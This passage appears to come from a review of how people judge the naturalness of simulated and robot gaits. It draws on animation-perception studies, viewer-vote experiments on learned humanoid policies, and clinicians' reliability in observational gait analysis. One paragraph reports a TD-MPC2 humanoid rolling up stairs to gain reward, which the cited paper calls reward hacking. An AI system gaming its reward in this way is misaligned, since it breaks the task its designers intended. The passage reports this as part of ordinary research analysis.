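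Replacing real video with an animated figure may reduce viewers' accuracy less than replacing a solid body with a stick figure. Hoyet, Multon and colleagues (2010), in *Can We Distinguish Biological Motions of Virtual Humans*, filmed a man lifting dumbbells of 2 to 10 kilograms while recording his movements with motion capture. They hid the dumbbell and blurred his face. Eighteen people compared a 6-kilogram lift with a lighter or heavier one, either on video or on a virtual human, and chose which was heavier. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats, although the viewers felt that the videos were easier because they could see muscles tense. The difference narrowly missed the usual cut-off for significance (p = 0.056), so with so few viewers a real difference remains quite possible.

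On video, people correctly judged the 2-kilogram lift to be lighter than the 6-kilogram reference in 97.5 per cent of comparisons, but correctly judged the 10-kilogram lift to be heavier in only 75 per cent. On some lifts in between, they did worse than the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing. They mostly thought the 5-kilogram lift was heavier than the 6-kilogram one, and fewer than 30 per cent of their answers rated the 7- and 8-kilogram lifts as heavier, so they were seeing a real difference between the clips and misreading it. Hoyet and colleagues suggest that the particular lifts they chose may be partly to blame, since nobody lifts the same weight exactly the same way twice. They could not fit a threshold curve to such irregular answers, but they estimate that viewers needed a difference of about half the reference weight. Their earlier measurements of the joints had separated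 lifts that differed by only 1 kilogram.

Simulator bodies fall between the stick figure and the solid runner. MuJoCo's standard humanoid consists mostly of capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. Its limbs have thickness and can cast shadows, but it has no fingers, muscles or face. A plain capsule looks the same however far it turns about its long axis, so a viewer cannot see a forearm twist unless the twist moves something attached to it. Hodgins and colleagues mention, among several possibilities, that the distinctive shapes of the solid runner's body parts make rotation easier to judge. None of these experiments tested a body made of capsules, so the size of the effect is unknown. A developer could reduce the problem by putting stripes on the limbs or by showing all the gaits in a comparison on the same body.

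### Perceived error and physical error

Researchers often measure error in generated movement as the average distance between each joint and its position in a reference recording. Such measures can be poor guides to what people see. Kucherenko, Peristy and Bütepage (2024), in *Evaluating the evaluators*, studied software that fills gaps in motion-capture recordings where the cameras lost sight of a marker. The usual score, mean squared error, did not correlate with how good the repairs looked to viewers, but other measurements agreed better. *Quality assessment of 3D human animation* (2025) reports that a simple weighted formula, fitted to viewers' realism scores, reached a correlation of 90 per cent with such scores. Measurements can evidently predict naturalness quite well when researchers choose and weight them with viewers in mind. Whether naturalness predicts physical plausibility is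 a separate question.

*PP-Motion* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compared how natural movements look with how physically possible they are, on a large scale. It started from MotionPercept, a collection of human movements that AI models made from a written prompt or the name of an action. MotionPercept has 17,521 groups of four clips from one set of models and 201 groups from another, called FLAME. People had picked the best or worst clip in each group. These choices record naturalness only as "better" or "worse", so two bad clips count as equal even if one is far less physically possible than the other.

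Zhao and colleagues then gave every clip a physical score. They trained a controller to make a simulated human body imitate the clip as closely as it could under the simulator's physics. They trained it on the whole collection first, and again on each clip separately. The physical error is the distance between the original movement and the imitation:

physical error = ‖x − x′‖

where x is the original movement and x′ the corrected one. A clip that needs only a small correction counts as nearly feasible. If the character floats above the floor, for example, the imitation has to bring it down, and the distance grows.

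They do not report a direct correlation between the human choices and the physical scores. The closest evidence comes from MotionCritic, an AI model that other researchers had trained to predict the human choices. On the larger part of the collection, it picked the same clip as people did in 85 per cent of pairs, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with the physical scores (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). This means that one set of scores accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation in the other. On the FLAME clips, MotionCritic matched people in 68 per cent of pairs, and its correlation with the physical scores was 0.15.

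The agreement also depended on the action. Across twelve actions, the correlation ranged from −0.28 to 0.69. A negative value means the more natural-looking clips tended to need larger corrections.

Simple physical measurements were poor predictors of the human choices. Choosing the clip with less foot sliding matched people's preference in 52 per cent of pairs, and choosing the one with less sinking into the floor matched it in 51 per cent, where chance would give 50. Pražák and colleagues did find that people notice and dislike slides of 2 centimetres, but their clips differed mainly in the sliding, while generated clips can differ in everything at once. A viewer may notice a sliding foot and still prefer that clip because the other one has a strange posture. Zhao and colleagues show a pair in which people preferred a clip with floating and sliding to a more physically plausible one.

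These figures probably understate the true agreement, because both scores contain errors. MotionCritic is an imperfect stand-in for human viewers. The physical score depends on the skill of the controller, which might imitate a difficult but possible movement badly. For the FLAME clips, the second round of training reduced the average error in joint position from 69 to 54 millimetres. So at least 15 of the original 69 millimetres came from the controller's lack of skill rather than from faults in the movement, and further training might reduce the error again.

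Zhao and colleagues also trained a model, PP-Motion, on both the human choices and the physical scores. Its correlation with the physical scores was 0.73 on the larger part of the collection, and it matched the human choices slightly more often than MotionCritic did. They take the higher agreement as a sign that physical scores can help a model predict human judgement, but the gain is very small, from 85.07 to 85.18 per cent of pairs. On the FLAME clips, agreement rose from 67.66 to 68.82 per cent, or seven more pairs out of about 600. The rise in the physical correlation gives much stronger support to a different conclusion, that a single score can follow physical error closely and still agree with people as often as a score trained on their choices alone. For most pairs, then, a score can meet both standards, but a viewer's preference alone is weak evidence that a movement is feasible.

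### From known errors to learned gaits

Measuring a detection threshold requires a scale for the size of the error and an unaltered original for comparison. Learned gaits usually have neither. Nobody can say how many millimetres of error a humanoid's one-legged hop contains, and there is no correct recording of a half-cheetah running. A policy's faults also tend to occur together. A limp alters the timing of the feet, the tilt of the trunk and the swing of the arms, whereas most of the animation experiments changed one thing at a time.

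The viewers in those experiments also had help. Hodgins and colleagues told their viewers that the changes would affect only the upper body, and offered a prize for the best score. Harrison and colleagues told people after each answer whether they were right. A developer looking at a new policy does not know which part of the body to watch or whether anything is wrong, so the thresholds may well overstate how easily a developer would notice an error. But a developer can pause, replay and slow down a clip that the viewers saw only once.

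Nearly all of this work used human bodies or figures modeled on them, and people have watched other people walk all their lives. Even clinicians who assess patients' gaits can compare them with healthy walking. Few viewers have a similar standard for a four-legged robot, let alone for a half-cheetah. The results of Reitsma and colleagues suggest that viewers would be less sensitive to at least some errors on such bodies, but the movements they tested were flights through the air, and a gait consists largely of contact with the ground.

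PP-Motion's physical score has a different weakness when applied to learned policies. The score measures how much a movement must be corrected to become physically possible, which is useful for generated clips because they can show impossible movement. A rollout already comes from a physics simulator, so the same simulator would make no correction, even for a half-cheetah cartwheeling at 180 kilometres per hour. To expose an exploit, the researcher would have to attempt the movement in a more accurate simulator or on a real robot.

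The thresholds are most useful for small faults, such as a slight foot slip or a tremor in the trunk. A half-cheetah on its back is so far beyond any threshold that no experiment is needed to show people can see the fault. Researchers can also ask people to vote between learned gaits. This requires no error of known size, but it measures which gait people prefer, not whether they can detect an error.

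## Studies asking viewers which learned gait looks natural

Researchers usually get outside opinions on learned gaits by showing people several and asking which looks best. Four studies published between 2023 and 2026 did this, with 14 to 51 viewers each. Some of the votes were nearly unanimous, but they covered only a few clips, and the studies did not all ask the same question.

### What the viewers saw and answered

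The most one-sided vote comes from *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024), which introduces Puppeteer, a method for controlling a simulated humanoid with 56 joints. The lower of Puppeteer's two parts learns to copy 836 recordings of human movement. The upper part then learns the task and steers the lower part by setting target positions for the head, hands and feet. The comparison method, TD-MPC2, uses the same learning algorithm but controls every joint directly and uses no human recordings. Both methods were rewarded for forward speed on five tasks and reached similar returns on all but stair climbing.

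The team showed 46 students pairs of clips about 10 seconds long, one from each method. The students said which movement looked more "natural" and "human-like", or that the two were equally natural. Every student judged two pairs for each task.

| Task | Puppeteer more natural | Equally natural | TD-MPC2 more natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running along a corridor | 90 | 2 | 0 |
| Jumping hurdles | 92 | 0 | 0 |
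| Going round walls | 89 | 2 | 1 |
| Jumping gaps | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Climbing stairs | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| All tasks | 449 (97.6%) | 9 (2.0%) | 2 (0.4%) |

The paper's main text gives slightly different totals, with 4 per cent of answers "equally natural" and none for TD-MPC2. It also says that the preference for Puppeteer was especially pronounced on the stairs. In the counts for each pair, however, Puppeteer did worst on the stairs, with 6 of the 11 answers that did not favour it. The difference is only a few votes and does not change the winner, but the counts do not support the claim about stairs.

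That claim matters because the stairs were the only task where TD-MPC2 clearly got more reward than Puppeteer. It moved faster by learning to "roll" up the steps, which the paper calls reward hacking. The task's termination rule should have discouraged this, since an episode ended when any part of the body except the feet touched the floor. Either the rule ignored contact with the steps, or the movement was not a full roll.

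Only Puppeteer had learned from recordings of people, so the vote shows that viewers can recognise the result of that training, but not whether the two-part design also helped. Testing the design would have required a comparison with a method that learned from the same recordings without it.

The paper supports the vote with two measurements it calls proxies for naturalness, both taken from the hurdles task and averaged over three seeds. Puppeteer's episodes averaged 100.6 steps over training, against 70.7 for TD-MPC2. At the end of training, Puppeteer's torso was 96 centimetres off the ground, against 85.9 for TD-MPC2.

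Episode length is a poor measure of naturalness because it mostly measures competence at staying upright. A humanoid that stood still would last the full 500 steps. Averaging over all of training also favours Puppeteer, whose lower part could already move like a person before training on hurdles began. Torso height is somewhat better because it can reveal the crouch that many learned gaits have, but a stiff body on tiptoe would score higher than a person bending their knees to jump. With only two methods to compare, even a measurement unrelated to naturalness has an even chance of favouring the one viewers prefer. A convincing test would rank many gaits by torso height and by votes, and compare the rankings.

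Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, asked viewers the vaguer question of which of two videos they preferred. Eureka is a system in which a language model writes the code for a reward, receives statistics on the resulting training, and revises the code. In one experiment, a person replaced the statistics with everyday comments on how a simulated humanoid was running and what it should do differently. (In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues also put people's feedback on videos into a language model's instructions.) Twenty students not involved in the research then compared a video of the humanoid trained with comments to one of the best humanoid trained without them, shown in random order.

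Fifteen students chose the humanoid trained with comments. Its forward speed was 5.58 in the simulator's units, 26 per cent lower than the other humanoid's 7.53, though Ma and colleagues call it "a bit slower". They also describe the preferred gait as safer and more stable, but this is their own impression from watching it. The students only stated a preference, and may have based it on naturalness, apparent safety or something else.

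Ratings can show how good each gait looks as well as which one viewers prefer. In *Benchmarking the Full-Order Model Optimization Based Imitation in the Humanoid Robot*, Chaikovskaya, Minashina and colleagues (2023) asked 51 people aged 16 to 70 to watch three videos of a simulated humanoid walking and rate each on a five-point scale. Most of the viewers (39) had never worked with walking robots. The team had trained one gait only to imitate reference movements, a second with a mixture of imitation and other rewards, and a third without imitation. An optimisation program had calculated the reference movements for a robot of this build, so they were not recordings of people.

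The median ratings for naturalness were 4.0 for pure imitation, 3.6 for the mixture and 2.3 for the gait without imitation. For coordination between the legs and upper body, they were 3.6, 3.4 and 2.2. The fractions are puzzling because the median of 51 whole-number ratings is the 26th in order, which must be a whole number. Perhaps viewers could give fractions, or the team averaged several answers or used another formula. The gait without imitation is rated so far below the others that the method of calculation probably doesn't affect its ranking, but the 0.4 gap in naturalness between the other two is less reliable.

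*LYRIC* (Han, Meng and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful design of the four. It trains simulated characters to follow written instructions, such as lifting a chair overhead and carrying it across the room. Fourteen people judged clips labelled only with letters, which the team reassigned at random for every trial so that nobody could learn to favour a particular method. In each trial, viewers chose which character moved most naturally and, as a separate question, which best followed the instruction or the recording it was meant to copy. With only one question, viewers may reward a character for completing the task when they are supposed to be judging how it moves.

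In 140 trials, the viewers compared the team's system for copying recorded movements with an earlier system, InterMimic. They judged the team's system more natural 78.8 per cent of the time and more faithful to the recording 64.7 per cent of the time. In another 266 trials, they chose among four systems for following written instructions, and the team's final version received 73.3 per cent of the votes for naturalness.

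Viewers could also answer "neither" instead of picking the least bad clip. The percentages for the first comparison seem to exclude these answers, because they add up to 100 without them and no whole number of votes out of 140 gives 64.7 per cent. If many viewers answered "neither", a score of 78.8 per cent would mean only that those who did choose a clip usually chose the one from the team's system.

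### Viewers and rollouts as samples

The vote in the Eureka study was 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent, but another 20 students might have voted differently. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95 per cent interval. Its lower end is the rate of preference, p, at which 15 or more votes out of 20 would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time:

sum over k from 15 to 20 of C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025

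where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k viewers from 20. The solution is p = 0.51. The upper end is the rate at which 15 or fewer votes would occur 2.5 per cent of the time, which is 0.91. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a bare majority to near unanimity among people like these students. If one student had voted the other way, the interval would have run from 46 to 88 per cent and included an even split.

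This interval accounts only for the choice of viewers. All 20 watched the same two videos, so the calculation treats those videos as fixed. If the slower humanoid happened to stumble less than usual in its video, every viewer saw that same lucky rollout. Showing the same videos to 2,000 more viewers would narrow the interval to a few percentage points, but it would add no information about other rollouts or about the gaits that other seeds would have produced.

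The Puppeteer vote is much more decisive but has the same problem. Its 460 answers concern only ten pairs of clips. If all the answers were independent, the 95 per cent interval for Puppeteer's share would be about 96 to 99 per cent. Counting each pair as one observation instead gives ten wins out of ten, and an interval of 69 to 100 per cent for the share of such pairs that Puppeteer would win. On the stairs it won two out of two, which gives an interval of 16 to 100 per cent. Even these wider intervals assume that the team picked the pairs at random, and the description of the study omits the selection method.

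To allow for both kinds of variation, an analyst can treat each rating as a sum:

rating = m + v + c + e

Here m is the average naturalness of the gaits that a method produces, v is how generous the viewer is, c is how much better or worse than average the clip is, and e is whatever is left over. If V viewers each rate the same C clips, the uncertainty in the estimate of m is

standard error = √(σᵥ²/V + σ꜀²/C + σₑ²/(V × C))

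where each σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in its subscript. Adding viewers shrinks the first and last terms but leaves the middle one alone. In this invented example, the standard deviations are 0.6 points for viewers, 0.5 for clips and 0.7 for the remainder:

| Design | Ratings collected | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 viewers, all watching the same clip | 20 | 0.54 |
| 2,000 viewers, all watching the same clip | 2,000 | 0.50 |
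| 20 viewers, each watching a different clip | 20 | 0.23 |
| 20 viewers, all watching the same 20 clips | 400 | 0.18 |

Multiplying the number of viewers by 100 hardly reduces the error, while giving each of the original 20 viewers a different clip more than halves it and takes no more of their time. But the analyst can then no longer tell a harsh viewer from a bad clip, so it is better for each person to watch several clips and for each clip to have several viewers.

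For votes, the same idea applies to the odds of preferring one method:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = m + v + c

where p is the probability that a given viewer prefers the first method in a given pair, m is that method's average advantage, and v and c are adjustments for the viewer and the pair. Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model. It can estimate how much of the disagreement comes from people and how much from clips, provided that the study has enough of both. Two videos are too few for any such estimate.

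Which clips to sample depends on the claim. A developer who wants to know whether one trained policy moves naturally should sample many rollouts of that policy from different starting states. A researcher who claims that a method produces natural gaits needs clips from many training runs, because rollouts from one seed usually share a gait. Different seeds can produce very different gaits, including hopping and walking backwards, as Mania and colleagues found with their humanoids.

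One objection to training many seeds is the computing time. In *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers*, training Puppeteer's upper part took about four days per run on one graphics processor, so 20 seeds of one task would take about 80 days of computing, not counting any new training of the lower part. The team ran three seeds, and its two pairs of clips per task were too few to cover them all. A team with only three seeds could still show clips from all three, pick the rollouts at random, and limit its claim accordingly.

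### Whether a natural gait is a competent one

Developers often hope that a natural-looking gait will also be a good one, and the best argument for this is about energy. Animals spend much of their energy on moving, so evolution should have favoured efficient ways of doing it. If training also discourages wasted energy, a robot built roughly like an animal may arrive at similar gaits. Resemblance to animal movement would then be a sign of efficiency.

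Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested part of this argument on the A1, a small four-legged robot. They trained three policies in simulation, one for each of three target speeds, without showing them any animal movement. Leaving out small penalties for drifting sideways and turning, the reward was

reward = 20 × v* − 20 × |v − v*| − 0.04 × P

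where v* is the target speed, v is the robot's forward speed and P is the mechanical power of its 12 motors. A robot that stands still earns nothing, because the first two terms cancel. A robot at the target speed earns 20 × v* minus the energy penalty, so the only way left to earn more is to use less power.

A different gait emerged at each speed. At 0.375 metres per second the robot walked, moving one foot at a time. At 0.9 it trotted, with diagonally opposite legs landing together. At 1.5 it bounced, spending about half of each cycle in the air. The footfalls came in the same order when the team ran the policies on the real robot. In simulation, the robot used 65 per cent less energy per metre when walking than it did under a conventional controller programmed with a walking gait. The saving was 47 per cent when trotting and only 3 per cent when bouncing.

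To compare the robot with much larger animals, Fu and colleagues used the Froude number:

F = v² / (g × h)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height of the hip. Animals of similar shape but different size tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number. The real robot trotted at 0.914 metres per second. With a hip height of about 0.27 metres, which the published figures imply, this gives 0.914² / (9.81 × 0.27), or about 0.32. The corresponding figure for sheep is 0.30. The robot's walk and bounce came out at 0.06 and 1.11, against 0.05 and 1.10 for sheep.

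The close match with sheep is less impressive than it looks, because the sheep figures are the speeds at which the animals change gait, while the robot's depend on target speeds that the team chose. The order of the gaits is stronger evidence, since nobody programmed it. But Fu and colleagues identified the gaits from the pattern of footfalls, and a robot can trot like a horse while swinging its legs in an ugly way. They did not ask viewers whether the gaits looked natural.

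The experiment also shows that training for efficiency can produce an animal-like gait, but this doesn't justify a viewer's inference that an animal-like gait is efficient. Even an efficient gait may not be competent, since it can use little energy and still end in a fall at the first push.

A competent gait may look irregular on difficult ground. When Fu and colleagues trained the robot on rougher simulated ground and then ran it over rocks and loose planks, its steps lost their regular rhythm. When a plank moved under a front foot, the robot broke its stepping pattern to keep its balance. Animals also step irregularly on uneven ground. A viewer who couldn't see the planks might mistake a well-timed correction for a fault.

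The most effective gait for a body unlike ours may look odd, even on flat ground. Chaikovskaya and colleagues note that a humanoid robot usually has a lower centre of mass than a person, so a walk that saves energy for a person is not the best one for the robot. Fu and colleagues warn that gaits copied from reference movements look realistic but need not be efficient for the particular robot. The argument from evolution weakens as a body differs more from any animal. The six-legged robot that walked on its elbows had no animal model for that gait, but the gait met the goal its designers had set.

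The 2023 walking study is the clearest example of a mismatch between how natural a gait looks and how robust it is. Besides collecting ratings, Chaikovskaya and colleagues pushed the simulated humanoid 300 times in each of several tests and counted how often it recovered.

| | Imitation only | Mixed rewards | No imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median naturalness (out of 5) | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Recovered from a straight push | 25% | 29% | 58% |
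| Recovered from a twisting push | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| Recovered from both at once | 9% | 30% | 52% |
| Energy cost of walking (lower is better) | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.91 |

In all three recovery tests, the policy with the least natural gait did best and the one with the most natural gait did worst. The latter also failed to reach the top commanded speed of 1 metre per second. Chaikovskaya and colleagues describe the mixed gait as nearly as robust as the one without imitation, but that is true only for the twisting push. They explain that a body has to depart from its reference movement to recover, and a strong reward for imitation discourages this.

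Both of the more natural gaits, however, used much less energy than the third, as one would expect from the argument from efficiency. The references may have contributed to this, because the optimisation program had calculated them for the robot's own build. Using a recording of a person as the reference might not have saved as much energy.

The push results support only limited conclusions. With only three policies, two unrelated rankings would be exact opposites one time in six. The robot's commanded speed was zero during the pushes, so the tests did not measure how well it recovers while walking forward. The rewards also differed in ways besides imitation. The first policy received no penalty for falling and no reward for following speed commands, which may explain much of its weakness. Still, the policy that viewers rated highest was the most likely to fall when pushed, so the ratings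 would have been a poor guide for choosing a policy to use in a crowded room.

In Han and colleagues' study of characters that follow instructions, controllers that produced more natural movement mostly had higher success rates too. The success rates below are for recordings of a person whose movements the controllers had not learned from. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so lower jerk means smoother movement.

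| Controller | Votes for most natural | Success rate | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final version, with extra training in the simulator | 73.3% | 90.3% | 257 |
| Same controller before the extra training | 25.2% | 74.2% | 281 |
| Rival that plans the whole movement once | 1.1% | 74.2% | 647 |
| Rival that keeps replanning | 0.4% | 37.8% | 671 |

The controller with the most votes also had the highest success rate. The two in the middle had identical success rates, but the smoother one received more than 20 times as many votes as the other, which was the better of the rival controllers. Viewers seem to have responded to the rivals' jerky movement. Asking viewers to pick only the most natural clip exaggerates such gaps, because a viewer's close second choice gets no credit.

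These success rates are also a weaker measure of reliability than they seem, because Han and colleagues gave each controller repeated attempts at a task and counted it as solved if any attempt worked. A controller that succeeds half the time would solve 87.5 per cent of its tasks with three independent attempts at each. Someone deciding whether to trust a robot with a heavy box needs to know how often a single attempt works.

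In the same work, when Han and colleagues removed the rewards for good contact between the hands and the object, movement became smoother but the task succeeded less often. Jerk fell from 257 to 234, the movement became very slightly more like recorded human movement, and the success rate fell from 90.3 to 85.8 per cent. They conclude that smooth, lifelike movement does not guarantee a working grip. They also suggest that reaching again for an object or changing one's grip departs from common human patterns, so a character that makes no such corrections can look better even though it succeeds less often.

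How much naturalness reveals about competence therefore depends on how the policy learned it. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 30 per cent of policies are competent. Among policies that nobody trained to look natural, 80 per cent of the competent ones and 20 per cent of the rest happen to do so. Then the chance that a natural-looking policy is competent is

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63 per cent

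Seeing a natural gait has doubled the viewer's confidence. Suppose instead that the policies learned by copying recordings of people, so that 95 per cent of the competent ones look natural, and so do 90 per cent of the rest. By the same calculation, a viewer who sees a natural gait can be only 31 per cent confident that the policy is competent, barely more than before watching. A lifelike trot from Fu and colleagues' robot is therefore better evidence of an efficient gait than a lifelike stride from Puppeteer, whose training began with 836 examples of human movement.

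## How reliably clinicians judge walking from video

When people vote between two learned gaits, no measurement can prove their preference wrong. Doctors and physiotherapists who watch patients walk make more specific judgements, such as whether the knee straightens fully before the foot lands, and researchers can check these against instrument measurements. Much of this research uses videos of children with cerebral palsy, a movement disorder caused by damage to the developing brain.

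### How clinicians watch a walk

Observational gait analysis means judging a person's walk by eye, live or on video, usually one joint at a time. The observer follows each leg through stance, when the foot is on the ground, and swing, when it is in the air. The review *Gait Analysis in Prosthetics* points out that people normally take about 105 steps a minute, too fast for the eye to separate the parts of the movement.

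Three-dimensional gait analysis, which uses motion capture to measure joint angles, is more exact than judging from video. Brodke, Makaroff and Kelly (2023), in *Slow-motion smartphone video improves interobserver reliability of gait assessment*, note that the equipment is expensive and that many clinics lack it, so clinicians often work from ordinary video and a scoring form.

The Edinburgh Visual Gait Score is a common form for judging how people with cerebral palsy walk. Read, Hazlewood and colleagues introduced it in *Edinburgh Visual Gait Score for use in cerebral palsy* (2003). It has 17 items for each leg, and the observer scores each item 0 for normal, 1 for a moderate fault or 2 for a marked one. Read and colleagues filmed patients before and after surgery while a motion-capture system recorded them, and the scores correlated well with the system's measurements. A systematic review,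 *Observational gait assessment tools in paediatrics*, rated the form the best of five for children with cerebral palsy, but found none as consistent as instruments.

### Reliability, validity and kappa

Reliability is how closely observers agree with one another or with their own earlier scores. Validity is how closely their scores match instrument measurements. Poor reliability limits validity. If two clinicians give yes-or-no answers about 100 clips and disagree on 20, one of them must be wrong about each of those 20. At least 20 of their 200 answers are therefore wrong, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 90 per cent. But good reliability does not guarantee validity, because both clinicians may be wrong about any of the other 80 clips.

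The percentage of clips on which observers agree can be misleading, because some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of clips on which the two observers agree. The share on which they would agree by chance, pₑ, assumes that each gives the same number of "yes" answers as before but scatters them at random. In this invented example, two clinicians look for two faults in 100 clips:

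| | Stiff knee (common) | Twisted pelvis (rare) |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "yes" | 40 | 2 |
| Both say "no" | 40 | 78 |
| Only the first says "yes" | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second says "yes" | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 79% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |

For the knee, each clinician says "yes" to half the clips, so pₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. For the pelvis, each says "yes" to only 12 clips, so pₑ is 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.79. They agree on 80 clips mostly because both nearly always say "no". Of the 22 clips that at least one clinician says "yes" to, they agree on two.

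Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, such as a 1 where the other observer gave a 2. Many gait studies instead report the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients. Like unweighted kappa, both measures are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement.

### How far clinicians agree with one another

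Early studies found limited agreement. Brunnekreef, van Uden and colleagues (2005) review them in *Reliability of videotaped observational gait analysis in patients with orthopedic impairments*, and call the reliability that Krebs, Edelstein and Fishman found in 1985 moderate. Eastlack and others (1991) found only slight to moderate agreement among raters watching patients with rheumatoid arthritis, even though the raters could use slow motion or freeze the picture.

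For their own study, Brunnekreef and colleagues edited videos of 30 patients with hip, knee or ankle problems into one-minute clips. Ten raters filled in a form with 12 yes-or-no items, and did so again at least three weeks later. They could replay, slow down or freeze the clips as often as they liked. The table gives intraclass correlations:

| Raters | With one another | With their own earlier answers | With the experts' joint verdict |
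|---|---|---|---|
| 4 students | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 4 experienced physiotherapists | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 2 experts | 0.54 | 0.72 | – |

The students had never analysed a patient's gait, but they did about as well as physiotherapists with at least five years' experience of doing so. All the raters had first received a table of normal joint angles and watched a healthy person walk. The experts agreed with each other more closely, but they had written the form together, so their agreement may have come from shared definitions rather than better observation.

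The raters disagreed partly over how large a fault has to be before it counts. The experts judged that the knee bent too little early in stance in 24 per cent of cases, and the experienced physiotherapists in 53 per cent. The patients' steps also varied, so raters who froze the video at different strides may have disagreed and both been right. Brunnekreef and colleagues recommend counting a fault only if it recurs over several strides.

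### How far they agree with instruments

Four physiotherapists with an average of 14 years' experience took part in a study by Araújo, Kirkwood and Figueiredo (2009), *Validade e confiabilidade intra e interexaminadores da Escala Observacional de Marcha*. They scored videos of 23 legs, from 18 children with cerebral palsy, on a new 24-item form. Motion capture recorded the same walks. Agreement is in weighted kappa:

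| Part of the body | With their own earlier scores | With one another | With motion capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle and foot | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Knee | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Hip | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Pelvis | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

At the hip, the physiotherapists were consistent and agreed with one another fairly often, but their scores were only weakly related to the measured angles, which a study of reliability alone would have missed. Araújo and colleagues suggest that the hip is hard to judge because it moves together with the pelvis and through small angles. Some of the mismatch may also come from the standard, since any angle outside a narrow statistical range counted as abnormal, and observers cannot see where that range ends.

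Studies of the Edinburgh form have counted how often observers give exactly the right score. In *Reliability and validity of the edinburgh visual gait score for cerebral palsy* (Ong, Hillman and Robb, 2008), medical students matched three-dimensional analysis on 52 per cent of the items that had a numerical measurement, and experienced observers on 64 per cent. The seven raters in *Reliability and Validity of Edinburgh Visual Gait Score as an Evaluation Tool* (Duque Orozco, Abousamra and colleagues, 2016) agreed with the instruments 52 to 73 per cent of the time. In *Same patients, different professionals* (Ertan Birsel, Celik and colleagues, 2025), 15 surgeons scored with 55.5 per cent accuracy and 21 physiotherapists with 48.3 per cent, although both groups had received the same training.

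Random guessing among three scores would be right a third of the time, so these observers did better than chance. Requiring an exact match is also strict, because a 1 in place of a 2 counts as completely wrong. Still, an observer who is wrong on four items in ten can't safely decide on surgery from any single item.

Clinicians can do much better when they judge one well-chosen feature. In *Accuracy and reliability of observational gait analysis data* (2003), 18 physiotherapists watched videos of 11 stroke patients and rated how strongly the ankle pushed off the ground. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.84 with measured ankle power. Power isn't visible in a video, so they must have inferred it from the movement. The correlation shows that they ranked the patients well, but not that they got the amounts right. A physiotherapist who rated every patient two points too low would have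 the same correlation.

### Features that are easy and hard to judge

Observers generally judge the foot, ankle and knee better than the hip, pelvis and trunk. Duque Orozco and colleagues' raters gave identical scores 63 to 90 per cent of the time on items for the lower leg, and 60 to 76 per cent of the time on items higher up. In the orthopaedic study, however, sideways lean of the trunk and arm swing were among the most reliable items, while the experienced physiotherapists reached only 0.30 on whether the ankle pointed down far enough late in stance.

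How reliably clinicians judge a movement probably depends more on its size and direction than on the joint. Seven of the eight items with the best results in Araújo and colleagues' study concerned movement visible from the side, where joints swing through their largest angles. Rotation about a vertical axis is much harder to see. When the experienced physiotherapists in the orthopaedic study rated pelvic rotation, their agreement was 0.19 with one another and 0.13 with their own earlier answers. *Correlation Between Visual Gait Analysis and Functional Aspects in Cerebral Palsy* notes that markers on the pelvis and thigh can make such rotations easier to see. Stripes on a simulated limb might do the same.

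The evidence is mixed on whether severe walking disorders are easier to score. Brunnekreef and colleagues argue that they are, because the faults are larger. But in Duque Orozco and colleagues' study, agreement was 65 to 96 per cent for the children who walked best and 35 to 65 per cent for those who had the most difficulty. Faults may be harder to tell apart when a child has several at once. Some of the gap may also be due to chance agreement, because two observers of a nearly normal walk will both score most items 0.

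### The effects of slow motion, forms and practice

Brodke and colleagues tested slow motion in a randomised trial. They used a smartphone to film five children from the front and side, four with cerebral palsy and one with a typical gait. Eleven people then scored the videos at one-eighth speed on the Edinburgh form, and ten scored them at normal speed. Both groups could pause and replay. The table gives the intraclass correlation for all 17 items together and for some single items:

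| Item | Normal speed | One-eighth speed |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| How the foot first meets the ground | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Greatest upward bend of the ankle in stance | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Greatest upward bend of the ankle in swing | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Knee position at the end of swing | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Greatest straightening of the knee in stance | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Rotation of the pelvis in mid-stance | 0.01 | 0.25 |
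| Greatest bend of the hip in swing | 0.08 | −0.01 |

Overall agreement was only slightly higher in slow motion, and the 95 per cent intervals overlap (0.49 to 0.65 at normal speed and 0.58 to 0.73 in slow motion). Nearly all of the gain came from less experienced scorers, whose agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.63, while that of more experienced scorers went from 0.67 to 0.68. Agreement rose on six items and fell on ten, though the largest rises were much bigger than any of the falls. With only five children, the figures for single items are very uncertain. A value near zero on a hip item may even mean that the children's hips hardly differed, so the scorers had no real variation to agree about.

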